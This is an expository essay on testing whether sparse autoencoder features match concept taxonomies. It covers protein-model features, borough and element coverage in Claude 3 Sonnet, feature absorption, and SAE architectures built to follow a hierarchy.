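More than 80 per cent of Simon and Zou's features match no Swiss-Prot concept. An unmatched feature may be meaningless, or it may respond to something that the database describes only in broader terms or does not record.

A written description does not show which of these is true, since a language model can describe almost any feature. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an SAE for the 6-billion-parameter ESM-C model. Lu and colleagues' rule labelled only 21.3 per cent of the features in a different SAE on the same model.

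Some feature descriptions are narrower than the categories researchers compare them with. Hu and colleagues looked for the feature that carries the most information about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase, one of the seven main classes in the standard enzyme classification. The feature's description refers to the active site of one fold. Its mutual information with the class is 0.025, less than 5 per cent of what a perfect hydrolase detector would have in their data. It is therefore a very poor hydrolase detector, but it may still be a good detector of that fold.

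Firing together with annotated features is also weak evidence that a feature is meaningful. Kendiukhov found that 95 to 98.5 per cent of unannotated Geneformer features belong to groups of features that tend to fire together and include annotated ones. But each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups, and they contain nearly all of its features, so even a meaningless feature would probably belong to one.

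Setlur and colleagues tested whether the local shape of a protein explains where SAE features fire. Using structures predicted by AlphaFold, they described the 21 residues around each position with 44 numbers, mostly about how the chain bends, twists and touches itself. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers which residues make the feature fire. They compared its score with scores from shuffling which residues were marked as making the feature fire within each protein.

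| Layer of ESM-2 | Features significantly related to shape | Of these, score above 0.3 | Of these, score above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.01 here for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Shape is therefore somewhat related to nearly every feature but predicts only a few well.

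Even the statistical significance may be somewhat overstated. Features often fire on runs of neighbouring residues, and the chain's shape tends to be similar from one residue to the next, so a whole run can match a shape by chance. Shuffling residues individually breaks up these runs and makes chance matches look rarer than they are. A stricter control would shift each feature's whole firing pattern along the chain.

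The study gives better evidence that some features are more specific than the database's labels. Four features in layer 4 share the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". On one human protein, each fires on a different part of the domain, and the classifier predicted each with a score above 0.65. The shared label is too broad for all four, and a test that credits one correct firing per domain would not reveal this.

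Setlur and colleagues looked for more such cases by taking features with the same InterPro label and comparing which of the 44 numbers mattered most to each feature's classifier. By their measure, shape distinguished the features for 78 per cent of the 578 shared labels in layer 4. Two classifiers trained for the same feature might also rely on somewhat different numbers, so the 78 per cent figure needs a baseline from repeated training.

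A feature with no match in any database could be a discovery. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat a feature as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism if it helps predict a protein's properties but has no known function. Such a hypothesis is stronger if the feature responds to the same thing in unfamiliar proteins.

Setlur and colleagues took the classifiers they had trained on Swiss-Prot proteins and applied them, without retraining, to 50,000 families of microbial proteins that have little or no annotation. In layer 4, 376 features had a median score above 0.5 on the new proteins. One of these features, which responds to twisted sheets in the protein chain, scored 0.62 on Swiss-Prot proteins and averaged 0.73 on six of the new families.

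This suggests that the feature tracks a real shape, but it does not show what the shape does in those proteins. Most of the structures were AlphaFold predictions, which are less reliable for the microbial proteins. AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learn from patterns that evolution has left in protein sequences, so they could make the same mistake about a protein's shape. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity and checked a few cases against structures determined by experiment.

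## How many boroughs, elements and animals have a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can measure dictionary coverage for lists of everyday things as well as for protein concepts. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues searched for features for London boroughs, chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. They also found a rule relating how often a concept appears in text to the dictionary size needed to find a feature for it.

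### From a name to a feature

The researchers gave the model a short phrase ending in the name of a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each feature fires on. A person judged whether any of the explanations gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

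This judgement can depend on a single word. Under the researchers' rule, a feature explained as responding to mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count as a Feynman feature. If the explanation had "especially" instead, the feature would just barely count.

The procedure can overcount or undercount. It could count a feature for one park in a borough as a feature for the borough, because a feature only has to match part of the concept. But a few hundred features can be active on one token, so the procedure would miss a borough's own feature if it were only the sixth most active.

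### The boroughs and the four lists

In the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for about 60 per cent of London's boroughs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which discusses this result, gives the number of boroughs as 32, so 60 per cent is about 19. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, so it had information about boroughs for which the researchers found no feature.

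The researchers tested 100 to 200 names each for elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings, ranging from common to very rare. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer names. Elements that appear often in the training data almost always had a feature, while those that appear rarely or not at all did not.

The researchers report these results as the chance of finding a feature at each frequency, rather than as a total for each list. A total for animals would mean little, because it would depend on how many obscure animals they had included. But a total for the elements would have been a useful measure of dictionary coverage, because the periodic table is a short and complete list.

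### One over the number of live features

The three dictionaries differed in how many of their features were live. The researchers called a feature dead if it did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that a concept has an even chance of its own feature when its frequency is slightly below

1 / (number of live features).

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, this is 1/12,000,000, or about 83 mentions in every billion tokens.

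| Total features | Dead | Live features | Mentions per billion tokens for an even chance (slightly fewer in practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1,000 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

An element mentioned 200 times per billion tokens would probably have a feature in the largest dictionary but probably not in the two smaller ones. The chance that a concept has a feature rises gradually with the product of its frequency and the number of live features in the dictionary. This chance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of that product, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

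Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N live features covered the N most common concepts, the rarest would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. This would explain why the even-chance frequency falls as the dictionary grows, but not why it is so close to 1/N.

The exact position of the threshold is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers counted mentions by searching for a name with a space on each side, which misses "zinc" before a comma or full stop and counts the verb "lead" as the metal. Second, they counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. A name with 83 mentions per billion tokens would appear 0.83 times on average in such a sample, and the probability that it never appears is about e^(−0.83), or 44 per cent.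 A working feature that fires only on that name would then count as dead, so the largest dictionary could have more than 12 million live features.

By the same rule, Templeton and colleagues would expect to need about a billion live features, 83 times as many as they had, for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must also grow 83-fold. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of about 6,900, assuming the share of dead features stayed the same. This is a long extrapolation, because the rule is based on three dictionaries whose numbers of live features differ by a factor of only 12. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all with current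 methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

### Frequency in which data?

The researchers trained the SAEs on text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so they could not tell which of the two frequencies matters. A later experiment suggests that the SAE's training data matters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the largest dictionary had few features specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, they found more specific features. Claude 3 Sonnet had not changed, so the difference must have come from the SAE. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary, and the post does not give the number of features the extra text added.

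*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes a similar argument for training SAEs on a single domain. When a dictionary of fixed size is trained on broad data, most of its features represent the most common patterns, leaving few for specialist ones. An SAE trained on text about London might therefore have features for the missing boroughs without being any larger. So a coverage figure such as 60 per cent depends on the dictionary and its training text as well as the model.

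The figure may also depend on chance. *Position* (2025) trained several SAEs of the same size on artificial data and checked which features appeared in more than one. In the largest dictionaries, features that fired more often were more reproducible, with no sharp threshold. If the same is true of language models, a second SAE might have features for a somewhat different set of boroughs, especially among those mentioned less often.

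A post titled *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for such inconsistency in the safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues had listed. The author could match only seven of the 22 features from the smallest dictionary to a listed feature from the largest. A commenter objected that the lists were probably not exhaustive, so the other 15 might have had unlisted counterparts. The tally is therefore weak evidence that the largest dictionary lacked those features.

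### What a count of features leaves untested

If the search finds a feature for the borough of Camden, that feature fires strongly on one phrase about Camden, and a language model's explanation of it emphasises Camden. The explanation is based on other text, so the feature has probably fired on Camden more than once. But the study did not measure the feature's response rate or purity, so it did not test the category claim.

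To measure the response rate, a tester would need many passages about Camden, including some that describe it without naming it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes a simple version of this test, which is to plot the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activation on every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text. If the feature often failed to fire, the label would be in doubt even for the easiest inputs.

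The natural close negatives for testing purity are the other 31 boroughs. A feature for north London might fire on Camden, Islington and Haringey but have an explanation that mentions Camden because Camden dominates the examples. Camden in New Jersey is another close negative, since a feature that fires on both places may be responding to the word. Responding to the word is a particular concern for the elements, animals and foods, because their names are single words, which even an untrained network preserves. A feature for beryllium should therefore also fire on "the element with four protons", but the study did not test this.

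The study also gives no information about categories higher in the taxonomy. A dictionary could have a separate feature for each of 19 boroughs but none for London boroughs in general. It could also have no features for individual boroughs but one that fires on all 32, and so has perfect node coverage.

High dictionary coverage doesn't require specific features. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 159 map classes at least one unit matched. The 64 original dimensions of their satellite embeddings covered 151 classes, although each dimension matched many unrelated ones. Their SAEs covered between 111 and 146.

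### Concepts without a feature of their own

Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept can lack its own feature and still be present in the SAE's reconstruction. In their example, one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. (This assumes that Buffalo doesn't count as large.) In principle, five on-or-off features could distinguish all 32 boroughs, because 2⁵ = 32, even though a search for features specific to single boroughs would find none.

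A tester can treat such a combination as one unit that fires only when all its features do, as with the four skyscraper neurons. Each added feature can remove correct firings as well as false ones. If five features each fire on 90 per cent of the passages where they should, and their misses are independent, all five fire together on 59 per cent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this trade-off in SAEs trained on representations of images and of sentences from Yelp reviews. Adding features to a combination usually lowered F1 when few features were active at a time. When an intermediate number were active, F1 rose at first and then fell.

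Whether a concept gets its own feature depends partly on how SAE training penalises feature activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The penalty favours the nine, although they contain no new information. A dedicated feature reduces the penalty each time its combination appears, which may be one reason why common concepts get their own features first.

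Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, to express each direction as a combination of a small number of simpler ones. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and space. Another part, for words starting with a capital E, relates to the spelling of his name rather than to the man. To check the results, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts captured only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so a feature such as the one for Einstein may contain information that its parts leave out.

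A small dictionary sometimes loses information. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, Leask and colleagues found one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations but not all of it, so they may also have lost information about some boroughs.

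A tester could find out why a search found no feature for a borough by training one simple classifier to recognise the borough from the model's original activations and another to recognise it from the SAE's reconstruction of them. If only the first classifier succeeds, the SAE has lost the information. If both succeed, the SAE has kept the information, but either it is spread over several features or the search missed the right one.

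### Later work

No one appears to have published a repeat of the borough and element counts on a newer language model. In the nearest recent study, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the features with attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds, such as a striped belly, and with objects marked in everyday scenes. For each attribute, they found the best single feature and the best group of up to three, counting the attribute as present if any feature in the group fired. Groups matched better than single features for every type of SAE, so searching for one feature per concept would have understated what these SAEs contain.

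Larger untrained SAEs also matched more attributes by chance, so the researchers subtracted an untrained SAE's score from each result. Templeton and colleagues don't report this control, so chance matches could explain some of the increase in coverage between their dictionaries.

Klotz and colleagues then edited photographs to change only one attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the match with people's annotations improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries seemed to cover the attributes better, but their features were worse at tracking an attribute when only that attribute changed.

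The same test would be easy to run on text. A tester could take a passage about Camden, replace the name with "Islington" and adjust any details that no longer fit. A Camden feature should then stop firing. Repeating this for every ordered pair of boroughs would test each borough's feature against every other borough, and would take 992 edits per passage template.

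## When a unit for a category fails to fire on a subcategory

Suppose a feature fires on photographs of nearly every breed of dog but never on huskies. The label "dog" may be wrong, or a separate husky feature may be firing in the dog feature's place, which is called absorption. SAE training rewards absorption whenever one category lies inside another, so it is likely to turn up in any test based on a taxonomy.

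### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a general feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A small SAE might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has features for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics as a whole. Splitting does little harm to a test, because each narrow feature can still have an accurate label one level down in the taxonomy. Absorption is more troublesome because the general feature remains and still looks general, but fails to fire on parts of the category.

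Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem "absorption" and proved that the sparsity penalty can cause it. Suppose a network represents a dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. An SAE can rebuild this sum by firing both an animal feature and a dog feature. It can also change the dog feature's direction to "animal plus dog", so that the animal feature fires on other animals but not on dogs. Both solutions rebuild the network's representations perfectly, but the second needs less activation, so the sparsity penalty favors it.

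| Photographs | Number | Animal and dog features without absorption | Animal and dog features with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 5 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Other animals | 15 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| No animal | 80 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Total activation | | 25 | 20 |

Absorption can also be partial. If δ is its degree, from 0 to 1, the average activation per photograph is

p_dog × (2 − δ) + p_other,

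where p_dog and p_other are the shares of photographs that show dogs and other animals. Each increase in δ lowers the penalty without making the rebuilding any worse, so training pushes towards full absorption. (Many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1. The dog feature then has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild both parts, and the total is 22 instead of 20, which is still less than 25.)

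With full absorption, the animal feature has perfect purity and a response rate of 75 per cent. Its top images would all show animals, so a researcher who looked only at those would probably not notice that dogs were missing.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with a more general one, the general concept's feature did not fire on inputs that contained the specific concept. In a variant where the general concept varied in strength, its feature still fired on some of these inputs, but at 0.22 instead of 1, so whether they count as misses depends on the threshold for counting a feature as firing.

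### First letters as a category system

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words as categories, because membership is exact. "Short", for example, clearly belongs with the words that start with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, prompts that listed some words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. The model does this well, so it has information about which letter a word starts with.

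For each letter, the study trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise words starting with that letter from the model's activations, then looked for SAE features that did the same. No SAE did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few features active at a time, letter features tended to fire rarely on words starting with other letters, but they missed many words starting with their own. In SAEs with many active features, letter features tended to miss fewer of their own words but fire more often on others.

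One feature for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. It was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" probe as the main feature was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S" information. Switching this feature off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other feature had a comparable effect. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

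They turned this case into a general measure. They took words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's main features were silent. A word counted as absorbed if one feature affected the model's answer clearly more than any other, and if that feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The absorption rate is then

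absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly.

The 0.025 requirement is a weak filter because a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations would pass about 12 per cent of the time. Most of the evidence therefore comes from switching features off. The feature for "short", however, had a similarity of 0.12, far higher than chance would produce.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained on two other models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in SAEs with fewer features active at a time, and it varied widely between letters. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words for which several features do the absorbing together. The measure also works only up to layer 17, because by later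 layers the model has copied the letter information to another position in the prompt.

### Parents and children in image SAEs

Absorption is one of several ways an SAE's features can fail to form a proper hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a general "parent" feature and its more specific "children".

| Requirement | For a "dog" parent with a "husky" child |
|---|---|
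| Interpretability | Both features stand for something a person can recognise |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The husky feature is more specific than the dog feature |
| Sibling similarity | The husky feature resembles the parent's other children, such as "poodle" |
| Activation implication | The dog feature fires whenever the husky feature does |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, the dog feature is usually at least as active |
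| Frequent refinement | When the dog feature fires, some breed feature usually fires too |
| Conditional correlation | The dog feature is more active when its breed features are more active |

The score for activation implication is

P(parent fires | child fires),

which is the dog feature's response rate on the inputs that activate the husky feature. A low score indicates what Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption, in which the child silences the parent. In soft absorption, both features fire, but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. A dog feature with soft absorption would respond least to the clearest huskies, so a tester with a high threshold might miss typical huskies and catch doubtful ones.

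They trained six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4, with about 6,100 features in each SAE. The types behaved differently on CLIP.

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK) | 2,120 | Sensible groups, but parents and children fire at inconsistent strengths |
| Group-weighted sparsity (EWG) | 974 | No meaningful improvement on the standard type |
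| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | Less absorption, but mostly abstract features |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | Deepest hierarchy, and parents fire with their children more often |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 | Parents and children fire together, but the children often have no clear meaning |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | Too few features fire together to form a hierarchy |

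All five types with a hierarchy had many feature families in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened, so none of them had solved soft absorption.

The study gives little information about how common hard absorption is. In every case except H-SAE, the researchers had to infer which features were parents and children, and they linked two features only if the parent fired on at least about 90 per cent of the child's firings. High implication scores follow from this rule. A dog feature that never fired on huskies would not be linked to the husky feature, so the worst cases of absorption would not appear in the results. A tester could avoid this problem by matching features to "dog" and "husky" separately, taking the link between them from WordNet, and then computing the implication score.

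### Why firing together does not make a parent and child

Two features can also have a high implication score without being parent and child. A feature that fired on every input would have a perfect score as the parent of every other feature. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found less extreme cases in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. One feature had no interpretable meaning but fired on 20 per cent of tokens, including almost all of those where many narrower features fired. Another responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but had a perfect score as the parent of a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired weakly on those words.

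Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both the parent and child features to align with that of a probe trained to detect the inputs on which the child fires. The time feature aligned well with two child features that responded to particular kinds of time expression, but much less well with the politics feature.

The paper's own architecture, Tree SAE, assigns each child a parent and lets the child fire only when its parent does. It produced more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than the other SAEs tested, though some of its assigned pairs still failed the condition on directions.

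Even when both conditions hold, the child may not be a kind of the parent, since related topics can also share a direction. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), who designed H-SAE, show a "marriage" feature with a child for "divorce" in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Grandien and colleagues found a chicken feature with a child for eggs, and a "pool" feature whose children covered both swimming pools and billiards. These links make sense as associations, but they don't belong in an is-a taxonomy, because a divorce is not a kind of marriage and an egg is not a kind of chicken.

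### When absorption is a fair defence of a label

A dog feature may miss huskies because of absorption, or because it responds to something narrower than the label says, such as dogs that don't look like wolves. Finding a husky feature in the dictionary doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a large dictionary may well have one in either case. The absorption explanation becomes testable if its defender names the absorbing feature, shows that it fires on the missed huskies and on no other dogs, and uses it to predict other inputs that the dog feature will miss.

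Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs of dogs, including 100 huskies, and the dog feature misses 90 huskies and 20 other dogs. The husky feature fires on 88 of the missed huskies and on almost no other dogs. Absorption then accounts for 88 of the 110 misses, and the other 22 still count against the label. Suppose also that a snow feature fires on 80 of the missed photographs, but also on 300 where the dog feature fires normally. Snow didn't stop the dog feature from firing on those 300, so the snow feature is a poor explanation for the misses, even though it fires on most of them.

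When a unit misses only a few photographs, another feature may fire on all of them by chance. If a dictionary has 16,000 features and each fires at random on 1 per cent of images, an average of 1.6 features will fire on both of any two missed photographs, and 0.016 on all of any three. Real features are not independent, so coincidences will be more common than this. Anyone who searches the whole dictionary for a feature that covers the misses should therefore test that feature on new photographs.

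The absorbing feature must also carry the missing information. In this example, its direction should contain a "dog" component, and removing that component should make the network worse at treating huskies as dogs. The experiment on "short" met this standard. A probe should also classify the missed huskies as dogs. If it can't, the network may not have represented them as dogs, in which case there was no "dog" information to absorb.

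The strongest test of the two explanations is predicting where else the dog feature will fail to fire. Malamutes, for example, look much like huskies. If the husky feature doesn't fire on malamutes and no other feature has absorbed them, the dog feature should fire on them under the absorption account. If instead the dog feature responds only to dogs that don't look like wolves, it should not fire on them.

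The tester can extend this to every breed in the taxonomy. Before running the dog feature on any further breeds, the tester lists those that have their own feature with a "dog" component. Suppose that 6 of 20 breeds do, and the results are as follows:

| Breed has its own feature with a "dog" component | Dog feature misses the breed | Dog feature fires on the breed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 1 |
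| No | 1 | 13 |

If the misses were unrelated to the breed features, a match at least this good would occur about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the dog feature instead missed six breeds with no features of their own, absorption would not explain the misses.

A smaller SAE trained on the same activations provides another test of absorption, because it may have no husky feature. Without one, its dog feature should fire on huskies. If the dog feature still misses them, absorption by a husky feature cannot be the reason.

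An absorption defence that meets none of these conditions could excuse any miss, because some other feature is nearly always active on the same input. The defence is also harder to apply outside SAEs. CLIP's West Coast neuron could plausibly be absorbing American cities from the United States neuron, but CLIP was trained without the sparsity penalty that explains absorption in SAEs.

Even when absorption is confirmed, "dog" is not an accurate account of when the dog feature fires, because the feature still fails to fire on huskies. It may be true that every dog activates either the dog feature or one of its absorbing features. The tester then has to measure the purity of these features as a group, because each added feature can bring its own false firings. The reason for a miss matters little to someone who uses a single feature as an alarm. Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behaviour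 as a case where researchers would need a feature to fire every time.

### SAEs trained to follow a taxonomy

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these gaps by building the taxonomy into the training of three SAEs stacked on GPT-2 small. In its animal experiment, the lowest SAE has one reserved feature for each of 18 animals, the next has one for each of six classes, such as mammals and insects, and the top one has one each for vertebrates and invertebrates. Each training question is labelled only with its animal. If the lowest SAE recognises a cow, training pushes "mammal" to be the most active class feature in the next SAE and "vertebrate" to be more active than "invertebrate" in the top one.

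On questions about the 18 animals, including some with new wording, the correct class feature was the most active 86.9 per cent of the time. This is not independent evidence that GPT-2 has a unit for mammals, because the researchers chose which feature would stand for mammals and trained it to respond to them. They had also trained GPT-2 itself on questions such as whether a cow is a mammal. In a parallel experiment on biographical facts, accuracy at the middle level fell from 100 to 5.4 per cent when they removed the part of the training that ties features to the taxonomy.

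Testing on items left out of the SAE's training is more informative. Guo and colleagues used 24 new animals, four from each class, and 24 new biographical relations. A relation here is a type of fact, such as "uncle", which belongs under "extended family". For comparison, they picked the best-matching features from ordinary SAEs.

| New items | Level | TaxoSAE | Ordinary SAEs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
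| Animals | Class | 63.9% | 26.0% | 16.7% |
| Animals | Vertebrate or invertebrate | 76.1% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Relations | Middle | 91.4% | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Relations | Top | 94.8% | 59.3% | 33.3% |

The class features therefore respond to more than the animals they were trained on. Half of the new animals were placed in the right class at least 99 per cent of the time, and most of the errors came from a few animals, including sparrows, owls and ants. The 76.1 per cent score is only about nine points above what answering "vertebrate" every time would achieve. Sixteen of the 24 animals are vertebrates, so that answer would score 67 per cent if every question counts equally.

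The wording of the questions may explain part of the success with relations. The SAEs mostly placed "advisor" under immediate family, apparently because a question about someone's advisor has the same form as one about someone's father. Questions about a birth hospital probably also resemble the training questions about a birth city.

The class features did worse when a question named the class itself. On questions about mammals or insects in general, the right class feature was the most active 47.9 per cent of the time. On questions about vertebrates or invertebrates, the right top-level feature was the most active 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A feature trained on a category's members did not necessarily learn to respond to the category's name.

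All of these tests identify only which reserved feature is most active. They do not show whether the mammal feature stays inactive on questions about chairs, so they do not measure purity against anything outside the taxonomy.

*ProtSAE* applies the same idea to protein models. It reserves features for known concepts, such as molecular functions and binding sites, and uses database annotations to train a predictor to recognise each concept. When the predictor detects a concept, the method raises the activation of that concept's feature to at least the average of the unreserved features. Training also penalises violations of logical rules, such as that one function is a kind of another.

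A good match with the same annotations is then partly a result of the training. Testing on new proteins would show whether the features generalise, but it would not reveal errors in the database. If annotators have systematically left a function unmarked in some family of proteins, training treats those proteins as non-members and teaches the feature not to fire on them. The feature would agree with the database on new proteins from that family and still be wrong, and exposing the error would take evidence from outside the database.

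Researchers can also keep part of the taxonomy out of training. Guo and colleagues withheld individual animals, but every class in their test had members in the training set. Reptiles would be a harder test because the taxonomy has no reptile class. The vertebrate feature should still fire on snakes and crocodiles, but none of the six class features should.
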